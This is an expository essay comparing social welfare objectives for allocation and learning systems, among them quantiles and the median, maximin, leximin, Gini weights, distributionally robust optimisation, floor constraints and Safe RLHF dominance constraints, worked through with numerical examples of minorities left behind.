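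Ordinal covariance rules out the mean. Suppose three people have utilities of 0, 6 and 9, and the rule gives the mean, 5. Some increasing rescaling leaves 0, 6 and 9 unchanged but moves 5 to 4. Nobody's utility has changed, so the rule must still give 5, yet the axiom requires it to give 4. The same contradiction arises for any value other than 0, 6 or 9, so the social utility must be one of the three people's own utilities. An increasing rescaling can also turn 0, 6 and 9 into any other three rising numbers, so the rule must pick the same rank every time, provided that it doesn't matter who holds which rank.

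If a rule may depend on who has which utility, other rules also qualify, such as "the higher of Ann's utility and the lower of Bob's and Carol's". Marichal proves a parallel result in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*: continuous rules of this ordinal kind reduce to combinations of maximums and minimums if they return the common value whenever everyone has the same utility. Chambers gets from there to quantiles in *Quantiles and Medians* by taking each person's share of the population as given and adding the requirement that the rule respect stochastic dominance. In a population of fixed size, this means that a policy at least as good as another at every rank must not score lower.

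Chambers also finds that the theorems still hold if ordinal covariance applies only to concave rescalings. Designers who are sure that they should apply some concave rescaling to utilities, but want a score that respects every such rescaling, must therefore use a quantile. If reversing the sign of everyone's utility must also reverse the sign of the score, that quantile has to be the median, because its rank is the same counted from the top as from the bottom. This condition treats good and bad symmetrically, and someone who wants to protect people from harm has little reason to accept it.

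Rostek finds five axioms for choices between gambles that hold exactly when the person choosing maximises some quantile. Under the central axiom, "pivotal monotonicity", every gamble has an event whose outcome determines how good the gamble is. The person's choices stay the same if better outcomes change but remain at least as good as the pivotal one, or if worse outcomes change but remain no better than it. In a population, the person at the chosen rank takes the place of the pivotal event.

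Social choice theory already had essentially this rule, called positional dictatorship, which Kevin Roberts defined in 1980, as Manski and Mullahy note. *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001) describes an ordinary dictatorship as one in which a named person's preferences always prevail, so nobody needs to compare that person's welfare with anyone else's. Under a positional dictatorship, the decisive person is whoever is at the chosen rank, who can be Ann under one policy and Bob under another. Finding that person requires comparing people's levels of welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that whoever evaluates the policies has to settle those comparisons beforehand, and others may not agree with them.

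### What quantiles give up

Maximising a quantile violates several axioms that maximising the mean satisfies, including independence, on which Harsanyi's proof relies. The counterpart of independence for populations is that people whom a choice does not affect should have no influence on it. Suppose two people would have utilities of 2 and 9 under one policy and 5 and 5 under another, while a third person's utility is the same under both. If the third person's utility is 10, the medians are 9 and 5, so the first policy is chosen. If it is 0, the medians are 2 and 5, so the second is chosen. In a system that keeps adding users, enrolling people whom a decision does not affect can therefore change the decision.

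Quantile maximisation also does not satisfy the usual forms of monotonicity and continuity. Rostek gives an example in which a median maximiser can win the same prize by betting on an event with a 30% chance or on one with a 20% chance. The maximiser is indifferent between the bets because the median result of both is no prize.

An equivalent failure occurs in a population when a policy makes some people better off and nobody worse off without raising the score. Manski called the resulting sets of tied options too large to be reasonable and proposed sequential quantile maximisation. The chooser lists several quantiles in order of priority and uses each one to break ties in those before it. Suppose a variant of policy A leaves its ten losers at 3 instead of 0. Both versions have a median of 12, but if the 0.05-quantile comes next on the list, the variant wins because its 0.05-quantile is 3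 rather than 0. If the list includes every rank, a policy that is better at some rank and worse at none always wins.

The repair has little effect when utilities are estimated from data, because the later quantiles matter only in an exact tie, and such ties are rare. If the original policy A raised its winners to 12.01 and the variant raised them to 12, the original would rank higher whatever happened to the other ten.

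### Pascal's mugging and the choice of a whole policy

In the blog post *Median utility rather than mean?* (Armstrong, 2015), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers the median for a different problem, gambles with a tiny chance of a vast payoff. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five pounds and promises in return to use powers from outside our universe to create an astronomical amount of happiness. He is almost certainly lying. But if he promises enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest makes the expected gain enormous, so an agent that maximises the mean hands over the money. A median maximiser refuses, because paying will almost certainly leave it five pounds poorer with nothing in return.

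Readers of the post replied that an agent can refuse the mugger in less drastic ways. Its utility may have an upper limit, in which case no promise can make up for a small enough probability. Or the probability it assigns to a promise may fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Maximising the median also means refusing many ordinary bets. For example, in a single choice, a median maximiser would not pay a penny for a 49% chance of winning a pound.

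Armstrong answers that an agent should apply the median to one "ultra-choice" rather than to each separate choice. The agent would list every policy it could follow for the rest of its life, work out the median result of each, and pick the policy with the highest median. He adds that the independence axiom then has nothing to apply to, because there is only one choice.

Maximising the median over a whole policy can lead to different choices from maximising it one decision at a time. Suppose a person repeatedly faces the odds of policy B, with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 15. The mean change is −0.6, so a mean maximiser always declines. The median change from accepting once is +1, so someone who maximised the median of each choice separately would always accept. After ten rounds, that person would probably have lost at least once, and their median total would be −6.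 A median maximiser who plans all the rounds together accepts only six, however many more are offered, because the chance of avoiding a loss is 53% over six rounds and 48% over seven.

A distribution's mean and median never differ by more than its standard deviation. When many independent gains and losses of similar size add up, the standard deviation of the total grows much more slowly than the number of decisions, so the mean and median per decision get closer together.

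### The seatbelt example

Armstrong tests the idea on seatbelts. Suppose each car trip without a belt carries a one-in-a-million chance of a death that the belt would have prevented. Buckling up is a slight nuisance, but no amount of it is as bad as dying. Someone who makes 400,000 trips without a belt has a 33% chance of being killed. They will more likely than not survive and avoid all the nuisance, so never buckling up has the highest median.

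Armstrong agrees that this is ridiculous, but he attributes it to looking at seatbelts in isolation. Suppose a life contains three million small risks, such as crossing the road without looking, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who took no precautions would almost certainly be killed. A median maximiser therefore skips as many precautions as it can while keeping the chance of death just under half. It skips about 693,000 (Armstrong uses a rougher figure of 500,000) and takes the other 2.3 million. A mean maximiser takes all three million. The two agree on more than three-quarters of their decisions, but the median maximiser has almost an even chance of a preventable death.

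He then considers injuries too. If every skipped precaution also carries a ten-in-a-million chance of a light injury, a person can skip only about 63,000 precautions before the chance of any harm reaches 50%. The chance of death is then about 6%.

A commenter objected that maximising the median doesn't make the agent care more about death than about light injury. A plan with a 49% chance of death and no chance of injury has the same median as an otherwise identical plan with a 49% chance of light injury and no chance of death. Armstrong replied that it is easy to construct single choices in which the median does badly, and that his claim was about many choices taken together.

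That reply works only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm. Suppose some precautions prevent only deaths, others prevent only light injuries, and all are equally inconvenient. Skipping a precaution against death raises the chance of harm by one in a million, while skipping one against injury raises it by ten in a million. The agent then avoids the most inconvenience for a given chance of harm by skipping the precautions against death, so adding more such decisions makes the result worse.

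The commenter's other example was house insurance, which pays out only after an unlikely disaster and so is worth nothing to a median maximiser. Rostek derives similar behaviour in a model of medical insurance sold at a fair price. In the model, only people with τ = 0 insure fully, and some with a higher τ buy no insurance.

Armstrong's argument is also limited when outcomes vary across people, because the mean and the median converge only if losses fall more or less independently on everyone. If policy B harms the same ten people in every round, each round raises the median by 1 while those ten fall further behind.

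### Averaging several quantiles

In a follow-up post, *Mean of quantiles* (Armstrong, 2015), he suggests a compromise, which is to average the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. More generally, one can divide the distribution into n equal parts and average the n − 1 quantiles that separate them:

[ Q(1/n) + Q(2/n) + … + Q((n − 1)/n) ] / (n − 1)

Armstrong asked whether this sum approaches the mean as n increases, and a commenter showed that it does. The sum approximates the area under the quantile function, ∫₀¹ Q(p) dp, which equals the mean whenever the mean exists. Armstrong notes that with a large enough n, the agent pays Pascal's mugger again.

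Policies A and C show how this happens in a population:

| Parts (n) | A: 90 at 12, 10 at 0 | C: 1 at 1,010, 99 at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 12 | 5 |
| 4 (quartiles) | 12 | 5 |
| 200 | 10.79 | 10.05 |
| 300 | 10.80 | 11.72 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 14.05 |
| Limit (mean) | 10.8 | 15.05 |

With 200 parts, only one of the 199 quantiles falls on C's single winner and A is still ahead, but with 300 parts, two quantiles fall on the winner and C overtakes A. Another commenter asked what the compromise should optimise and how to tell a good one from a bad one. Armstrong's post gives no criterion, so choosing n raises the same difficulty as choosing the exponent of a power mean.

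### What the median prevents

The strongest result in favour of the median is that it is insensitive to the size of very large gains to a few people. Policy C raises the mean because one person's gain outweighs the other 99 people's losses, but it lowers the median from 10 to 5. If the winner ended up with a million instead of 1,010, the mean would be about 10,005 and the median would still be 5. The median would also stay at 5 if the winner were a utility monster with even larger gains, or if one person's reward were recorded in the wrong units.

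Maximising the median stops any minority, not just a single person, from gaining at everyone else's expense. When 100 people all start at 10, the median can rise only if at least 51 of them end up above 10. If fifty people each gained a million at the expense of the other fifty, the policy would still rank below leaving everyone alone. To raise the τ-quantile, a share of more than 1 − τ must end up above 10, so at τ = 0.05 at least 96 of the 100 must do so. Maximising the median does not stop a majority from gaining at the expense of the rest, and policy A still comes first.

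## The case for protecting the worst off

Policy A has a higher mean and median than leaving everyone at 10, but it takes ten people down to 0. Some objectives rank it lower because they score a policy mainly, or only, by how the people at the bottom fare. Another approach keeps a score such as the mean but limits what a policy may do to anyone to raise it.

### Maximin and Rawls's reasons

Under maximin, doing nothing ranks above policy A no matter how much the other ninety people gain. Rawls justifies putting the worst off first partly by the veil of ignorance. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, his choosers have no probabilities for calculating an average, but they can still compare the worst position under each arrangement. *From Gravity to Confinement* (2026), a mathematical model of wealth redistribution, treats the chooser as someone who does not yet know which run of a random process will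 be their life.

Rawls also appealed to stability. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) summarises his argument that if a society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible, minorities consent to the arrangement and try to maintain it.

Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975 with the example of someone who has a bad job offer in New York and a good one in Chicago. Taking the good job means flying, so a maximin chooser takes the bad one, however small the risk of a crash. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients.

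A system that hands out phone calls or blood-sugar monitors makes small-scale decisions of this kind, and other people bear the losses when it is cautious. Suppose that in a group of 100, one person has a utility of 1 and gains 0.01 from each unit of budget, while the other 99 each have a utility of 5 and gain 1 from each unit. With 99 units, a planner could raise each of the 99 to 6. Maximin gives the whole budget to the one person, whose utility rises to 1.99. The others would get nothing until that person had received 400 units.

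Maximin is also sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose 100 people all have a true utility of 10, and the system estimates each one with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The lowest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, so the budget goes to someone who is no worse off than the others. Designers can reduce the problem by applying maximin to group averages, since averaging 100 independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.1. But a badly off person in a well-off group then gets no priority.

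### Leximin and levelling down

Many policies tie under maximin. Leximin, which Endriss (2010) defines in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. For example, utilities of (10, 11, 90) and (10, 12, 30) tie under maximin, but the second list ranks higher under leximin because 12 is greater than 11. Leximin is Manski's sequential quantile maximisation applied to every rank, from lowest to highest.

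Leximin also has the advantage that people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it. The median lacks this property and, as Endriss shows, so does maximin. The lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie under maximin because the lowest value in each is 1. If the first person had 11 in both lists, the lowest values would be 7 and 3, and the first list would win. Under leximin the first list wins in both cases.

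Like the median, both rules require only comparisons of people's levels of utility, with no common unit. However, a learning algorithm needs a number to maximise, and no function can represent the leximin ranking of all possible lists by a single number. Designers can approximate it by sorting the utilities from lowest to highest and adding them with weights 1, α, α² and so on, where α is close to zero.

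A common complaint about egalitarian views is that they favour making the better off worse off even when nobody gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. Suppose policy C's winner loses 1,005 units of utility, leaving all 100 people at 5. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because the lowest utility is 5 in both. Leximin ranks the new outcome as worse, because the highest utility has fallen and no other has risen.

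The objection is more serious for objectives that penalise differences between groups, because harming the better-off group narrows the gap. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) contrasts training that minimises only the worst case with its own method, which limits how far performance varies around a target level.

Some changes that leximin ranks as improvements still come close to levelling down. For example, it ranks a policy that leaves one person at 0.01 and everyone else at 0.02 above a policy that leaves one person at 0 and everyone else at 12.

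### Weights that fall with rank

Generalised Gini welfare avoids such extreme trades by giving everyone some weight. Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023), in *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, use the strict version:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

As before, s₁ is the lowest utility. Every weight is positive, so the score rises whenever one person gains and nobody else loses, and levelling down always lowers it. The weights fall as utility rises, so moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score if it narrows the gap between them. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, utilities of (5, 10, 15) score 8.33 and (8, 10, 12) score 9.33, although both have a mean of 10.

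For the population of 100, let the weights fall in equal steps from 100/5,050 for the worst off to 1/5,050 for the best off. Policy D then scores 10.5, doing nothing 10, A 9.73, B 7.97 and C 5.20. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility leaves this ranking unchanged, so it does not depend on where zero is set, unlike a ranking by the average of square roots. But the method needs a common unit of utility, and someone has to choose the weights. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of weights can place the objective anywhere between the mean and maximin.

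The lower-tail mean, a simpler member of the wider family, has a break-even point like the mean's. If everyone starts level and a share p, smaller than α, loses L each while the others gain G each, it rises only when

L/G < (α − p)/p

If p is at least α, no gain to the others can make up for the losses. Setting α to 1 gives the break-even point for the mean. The table shows the limit on L/G when 100 people start at the same level. A limit of 0 means that no gain is enough.

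| Objective | 10 people lose | 1 person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 99 |
| Gini weights falling in equal steps | 4.3 | 49.5 |
| Mean of the worst-off fifth | 1 | 19 |
| Mean of the worst-off twentieth | 0 | 4 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

Weights that fall in equal steps from the worst off to the best off give a single person who loses out about twice the weight that the mean does, so they protect very small minorities only slightly better than averaging square roots does. Weights that fall more steeply protect these minorities more, but more of the budget then goes to people who gain little from it.

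### Gini welfare in a learning system

Under a mean objective, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Yu and colleagues point out that with Gini welfare, a policy that chooses at random can be better than any fixed one. In the earlier example with three people and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, always picking the same loser scores 4.5, while drawing the loser by lot scores 6.

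If people are interchangeable, fairness in this sense does not require a lower mean return. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) proves this for systems in which many participants share limited resources, such as a taxi platform that assigns trips to drivers. If people's roles under any policy are shuffled at random, with every assignment equally likely, everyone's expected return equals the policy's mean return across people. A concave score that treats people alike is never higher for unequal returns than for equal returns with the same mean, so shuffling cannot lower it. Designers can therefore maximise the mean with an ordinary algorithm and assign the roles at random.

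The proof holds only if people respond the same way to the same treatment, so it does not cover the diabetes programme, where some patients gain much more from a monitor than others. It also establishes equality only in expected returns, so whoever draws a bad role still bears the loss.

Siddique and colleagues leave a trained policy unchanged and reweight the probabilities of its actions while it runs. A second network scores each action by its expected effect on Gini welfare, given how much reward each party has already received. They report that this greatly improves welfare while preserving the original policy's performance. The method applies only if the reward can be split into a separate reward for each party.

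### When poor service drives people away

The lower-tail mean at α is also the lowest average utility of any group that makes up at least a share α of the population. Under policy A the worst-off fifth average 6, so no group of 20 or more people averages less than that. Designers can therefore protect groups this large without knowing who belongs to them.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied a related idea to systems such as speech recognisers, which make more errors on minority accents. Standard training minimises the average loss, where a user's loss measures the system's errors for that user. In their model, new users arrive after each round and some existing users leave, at higher rates in groups with higher losses. The operator then retrains the system on data from the current users. A badly served group shrinks, so it has less weight in the next average and gets even worse service.

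In their simplest example, half the users are at position −1 and half at 1. The system picks one position for everyone, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. The share of a group that stays is e^(−loss). The best position is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. But this balance is unstable. If one group becomes even slightly larger, the system moves towards it until it serves only that group.

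Now suppose 60 of 100 users are at −1 and 40 are at 1. The table shows the result of applying the same rule for one round, before anyone new arrives.

| What the system minimises | Position chosen | Loss of larger and smaller group | Users who stay | Smaller group's share of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | −0.2 | 0.64 and 1.44 | 41 | 23% |
| Median loss | −1 | 0 and 4 | 61 | 1% |
| Worst-off group's loss | 0 | 1 and 1 | 37 | 40% |

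Minimising the median loss removes almost the whole minority in one round. Hashimoto and colleagues find a similar switch when the loss is the plain distance. Average distance is lowest at the median position, which jumps to whichever group is larger. Minimising the worst-off group's loss preserves the balance between the groups but keeps the fewest users overall in this round.

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss under any distribution within a set distance of the data, rather than the average loss on the data itself. The designer sets the distance by stating how small the smallest group could be. In practice, training uses only the examples whose loss exceeds a threshold, and squares the excess. This worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group above the stated size, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on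 every such group's loss.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of average-loss training in most runs, while robust training held it at about 80%. The researchers also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, then asked online workers to retype tweets from one group or the other and say whether they would keep using the system. Robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while both fell slightly for the majority. However, the workers were standing in for members of each group, and the researchers used their answers to simulate the changes over time.

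Robust training does not distinguish an underserved minority from bad data. Statisticians usually give outliers less weight to guard against them, but this method gives them more, so an attacker can create false high-loss examples that look like a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for loan or admissions decisions, because the examples it emphasises may not come from groups that have suffered discrimination. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* similarly criticises general robust bounds because they allow for data corruptions unrelated to demographic groups, so their guarantees may reveal little about how the system treats those groups.

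Later work often assumes that the groups are known. One such method is group DRO, which *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) traces to papers published between 2019 and 2021. Group DRO minimises the loss under the worst possible mix of the groups. That mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so group DRO is maximin applied to groups. MaxMin-RLHF applies the same rule to training on human feedback.

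### Floors and their prices

A designer can also keep the mean as the objective and set a floor cᵢ for each person or group:

maximise (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, subject to uᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i

A standard way to solve such a constrained decision problem is to attach a price λᵢ of at least zero to each floor and maximise

(u₁ + … + uₙ)/n + λ₁(u₁ − c₁) + … + λₙ(uₙ − cₙ)

The algorithm raises λᵢ, the extra weight on person i's reward, while that person is below their floor and lowers it once they are above. With these extra weights fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning in which person i's reward has a total weight of 1/n + λᵢ. Training finds the weights from the floors the designer chooses.

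In the budget example from Killian and colleagues, maximising the total gives the two groups utilities of 1 and 12. Guaranteeing the first group at least 3 requires splitting the two units evenly, which gives utilities of 3 and 8. When the objective is the total, the Lagrange multiplier on this floor is 1, because raising the floor by one point lowers the total by one point. With any lower multiplier, the best policy gives both units to the second group, and with any higher one, it gives both to the first. The policy can therefore switch back and forth during training, and designers have to average over the policies to get 3 and 8.

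If the floor is 6, no split of the two units can meet it, because the first group can reach only 5. The weight on that group's shortfall then grows without limit, and the group gets both units permanently. An infeasible floor therefore has the same problem as maximin, which puts no limit on the resources given to someone who can hardly be helped. Capping the weight prevents this, but the group's shortfall is then traded against other people's gains at a fixed rate, so large enough gains to others can override the floor.

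Another option is to set each person's floor at their utility under a baseline policy. Such floors are always feasible, because the baseline meets them. With floors at the starting point of 10, policies A, B and C fail and D passes. These floors rule out every sacrifice of a minority, but they also protect any existing advantage. If policy C were the baseline, the floors would rule out taking 1 from the person at 1,010, even if that raised the other 99 from 5 to 50.

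### Limits on a whole distribution

Designers can also compare a new policy with a baseline at every quantile, instead of setting one floor. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score an output's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, or cost. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. An average limit allows a few very harmful outputs if the rest are harmless enough, so Chittepu and colleagues want the trained model's costs to be no higher than a reference model's at any quantile. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

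Exact dominance is hard to optimise, so the method replaces it with a score. At each quantile, it subtracts the trained model's cost from the reference model's, counts negative differences as zero, and adds up the results. Training must raise the score to a chosen level. The reported answers are less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, including on a separate test set, with competitive helpfulness.

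The score rewards improvement but does not guarantee dominance. Suppose every output of the reference model has a cost of 1, while 99% of the trained model's outputs have a cost of 0 and the other 1% have a cost of 200. The average cost has doubled, but the score is 0.99 because the quantiles that got worse count as zero. If costs cannot be negative, the highest possible score is 1. To enforce dominance, the constraint would have to add up the cost increases at the quantiles where the trained model is worse and require that sum to be zero.

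These costs are also measured per output rather than per person. A reference model might give harmful answers to 10% of requests, spread evenly over its users, while a new model gives equally harmful answers to 8% of requests, all of which come from speakers of one dialect. The new model's costs are no higher at any quantile, but those speakers are much worse off.

Comparing quantiles of people's utilities would help, but it would still protect ranks rather than particular people. If Ann has a utility of 2 and Bob has 8, a policy that swaps their positions passes the comparison because every quantile stays the same, even though Bob loses 6. Requiring that no one fall below their own baseline utility would block the swap.

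### Helping the worst off first over time

Putting the worst off first usually lowers the mean in the short run, as in the budget example. But *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can raise average welfare in the long run. In the paper's model, a planner can help only M of N people at each step. A person who gets help gains welfare on average, and everyone else loses some. The "Rawlsian" planner helps those with the lowest welfare or those who would lose most without help. The "utilitarian" planner helps those with the highest welfare or those who gain most from help at that moment.

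Their main theorem has three conditions, apart from technical ones:

- **Matthew effect.** As people's welfare rises, help does them at least as much good and going without costs them no more than before.
- **Uniform bounds.** The highest and lowest possible gains and losses are the same for everyone.
- **Survival.** The planner has enough resources to stop anyone's welfare from falling below zero. With uniform bounds, this means that M times the smallest gain exceeds N − M times the largest loss.

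The Rawlsian planner then achieves at least as much average growth in welfare as the utilitarian one. The ranking reverses under a "ruin" condition, where M times the largest gain is less than N − M times the smallest loss.

As an illustration, suppose a planner can help one of four people at each step.

| Condition | Gain with help | Loss without help | Rawlsian growth per person | Utilitarian growth per person |
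|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 8 to 12 | 1 to 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Ruin | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 | −1.25 | −0.875 |

Under survival, the Rawlsian planner eventually lifts everyone to a level where help adds 12 and a person who goes without it loses only 1. The utilitarian planner ends up helping the same person every time, while the other three lose 2 at each step. Under ruin, the Rawlsian planner spreads help too thinly and everyone sinks to the level where help does the least good, while the utilitarian planner at least keeps one person rising.

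Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey, but generated the gains and losses themselves. The utilitarian rules led for the first few hundred steps before the Rawlsian rules overtook them. Choosing people at random reached the same long-run growth as the Rawlsian rules, but more slowly. The long-run advantage therefore comes from not neglecting anyone permanently, which does not require identifying the worst off.

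The utilitarian planner in this model is also short-sighted, because it maximises the immediate gain. A planner who maximised average welfare over the long run would have reason to help the worst off under survival too. The theorem therefore supports helping them first as a way to raise the mean, whereas Rawls held that their welfare should come first even when this lowers the mean.

The Rawlsian rule's advantage depends on the poor losing more welfare than the better-off. In simulations where losses were the same at every level of welfare, Rawlsian and utilitarian rules did equally well, and where better-off people lost more, utilitarian rules did best. The uniform bounds also exclude people who can hardly be helped, though in further simulations the Rawlsian rule kept its lead when people differed moderately. Wu and colleagues do not settle which kind of rule does better in cases between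 survival and ruin.

Another model gives a less favourable result. In the simulations in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), the policy that maximised short-term utility also accumulated the most utility over time, but with high unfairness between groups. A policy designed for long-term fairness accumulated less utility, though its total was still positive.

Governments face the same choice. Wu and colleagues describe how Austria, which had previously favoured the jobseekers most in need, introduced a system in 2020 that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and offered most support to those with intermediate chances. They suggest that before choosing a rule, planners use small pilot programmes to estimate how much people gain from help and lose without it.

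## Which losses each objective leaves out of account

Policies A and B both take ten people far below their starting point, and the median rises each time. The reason is easiest to see if we write the objectives in a common form, as weighted averages of the utility quantiles:

W = ∫₀¹ w(p) Q(p) dp

Q(p) is the p-quantile of utility and w(p) is the weight on that rank. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Acerbi's *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001) uses this formula with the sign reversed to measure portfolio risk. Fan, Qi and Xu's *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2026) uses it to compare rules for assigning treatments such as job training.

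*Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (Nguyen, 2026) derives the formula from five axioms for scoring gambles. Applied to a population, the axioms require the score to depend only on the distribution of utilities, never to fall when someone gains and nobody loses, and to rise by c when everyone gains c. If two lists of utilities rank people in the same order, the score of their sum must equal the sum of their scores. The fifth axiom is a technical condition about limits. The average square root is outside this family because it does not rise by c when everyone gains c.

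### What a loss costs at each rank

Suppose 100 people have utilities at least two units apart, and one of them loses a single unit. Nobody changes rank, so the score falls by the weight on that person's rank.

| Objective | w(p) | Worst off | 5th | 20th | 50th | Best off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median | all at p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
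| 0.05-quantile | all at p = 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of worst-off fifth | 5 up to p = 0.2, then 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard Gini welfare | 2(1 − p) | 0.0199 | 0.0191 | 0.0161 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| Maximin | all at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median protects the 50th person only against small losses. If that person's utility falls below the 49th person's, the two swap places and the median drops only to the 49th person's utility. A single person's loss, however large, can therefore lower a quantile by no more than the gap between two neighbours in the ranking, which is zero when everyone starts with the same utility.

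### Losses that cost a quantile nothing

Suppose n people all start at utility b. A policy harms m of them, where m is less than τn, and raises everyone else to at least b + g, where g is positive. The τ-quantile is the utility of the person ranked k-th from the bottom, where k is τn rounded up. Since m is less than k, that person is one of the gainers, so the quantile is at least b + g.

This proof does not depend on the size of the harm. If m is τn or more, the person at rank k is one of the losers, so the quantile falls no matter how much everyone else gains. When everyone starts at the same level, a quantile therefore reflects how many people lose but not how their losses compare with the others' gains. The mean does compare them, but if the losers are a small minority, their average loss can be many times the others' average gain before the mean falls.

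Policy B, for example, raises the median but lowers the mean. If its ten losers got −1,000 instead of −5, the mean would be −90.1 and the median would still be 11. Fan and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a new diabetes drug helps the low-risk majority and harms high-risk patients. Maximising the median favours prescribing the drug to most people even if the benefits are tiny, while maximising the mean may favour it only if they are large enough.

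If everyone starts with the same utility, the median never falls when fewer than half of the people lose, so a median objective cannot rule out any loss to a minority, however large. If people start at different levels, it protects those near the middle. For example, if three people have utilities of 5, 10 and 15, moving 4 units from the middle person to the best-off one lowers the median to 6. Taking 4 units from the worst-off person instead leaves it at 10.

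Lowering τ shrinks the minority that a policy can sacrifice, but doesn't protect the people in it. At τ = 0.05, a policy can ruin four people in a hundred without lowering its score. It could neglect 106 of the 2,127 mothers eligible for calls in ARMMAN's 2021 deployment, or harm 49,999 people in a service with a million users. To protect everyone in a population of n people, τ must be no higher than 1/n, which makes the objective maximin.

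A compromise between several quantiles also leaves some losses out of account. Nguyen considers a committee whose members each rank gambles by their own chosen quantile. Suppose one member uses τ = 0.05 and another uses the median. If the committee settles on a level in between, such as 0.275, it may prefer one option to another even though both members consider them equally good. Nguyen proves that a weighted average of quantiles avoids this only if all its weight is on levels that members use. An average of the 0.05-quantile and the median meets this condition, but in a population of 100 people who start equally well off, it would still ignore harm to four of them.

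Losses to a few people can also add up across decisions, so two decisions that would each raise a quantile on their own can lower it together. Suppose 100 people start at 10, and a decision takes 8 from each of four people and gives everyone else 0.1. The 0.05-quantile rises to 10.1. A second decision with the same effects but four different losers would also raise it to 10.1 on its own. Together, the decisions leave eight people at 2.1, and the 0.05-quantile falls to 2.1.

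In finance, a quantile of losses is called value at risk, and Acerbi rejects it as a measure of risk because of this kind of failure. He requires that the combined risk of two portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks. The only weighted averages of quantiles that satisfy all his conditions are those whose weights never increase from worse cases to better ones, such as the lower-tail mean. If the outcome is initially the same in every case and two decisions would each raise the lower-tail mean, making both raises it too.

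A limit on a quantile can even make the ignored losses larger. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro model investors who have to manage their value at risk. These investors often take more exposure to risky assets than investors without such a rule, and they lose more when losses occur. The paper proposes a rule based on the expected loss instead. The losses in this model come from chance rather than from differences between people, but in both settings the quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are.

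### Ten people sharing 60 units

When a system divides up resources, maximising a quantile can sacrifice a minority even though everyone could have had an equal share. Suppose ten identical people share 60 units, and each person's utility equals their share. The objective is the fifth-lowest share, which is the median as defined earlier. At least six people must receive that share or more, so it cannexceed 10. Reaching 10 takes all 60 units, so the optimum gives six people 10 each and the other four nothing.

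Equal division would give everyone 6. This is the maximin division, because giving ten people at least x each takes 10x units, and there are only 60. It also has a higher average square root (√6, or about 2.45) than the division that maximises the median (0.6 × √10, or about 1.90). The plain mean is 6 however the 60 units are divided, so it can't be used to choose between divisions.

Choosing a lower rank reduces the number of people left with nothing:

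| Share to maximise | People with nothing | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 6 |
| 2nd lowest | 1 | 6.67 |
| 3rd lowest | 2 | 7.5 |
| 5th lowest | 4 | 10 |
| Highest | 9 | 60 |

Moving from the lowest share to the second lowest takes 6 units from one person and gives two-thirds of a unit to each of the other nine.

### People who cost more to help

In this example, any four of the ten people could be the ones who get nothing. That changes if some people cost more to help than others. Suppose raising a person's utility by one point costs 1 unit for six of the people, 2 units for another two, and 4 units for the last two. The table shows the utilities that result from spending 60 units under each objective.

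| Objective | Six people at cost 1 | Two people at cost 2 | Two people at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 10 each | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of worst-off half | 6 each | 6 each | 0 |
| Average square root | 8 each | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| Maximin | 3.33 each | 3.33 each | 3.33 each |

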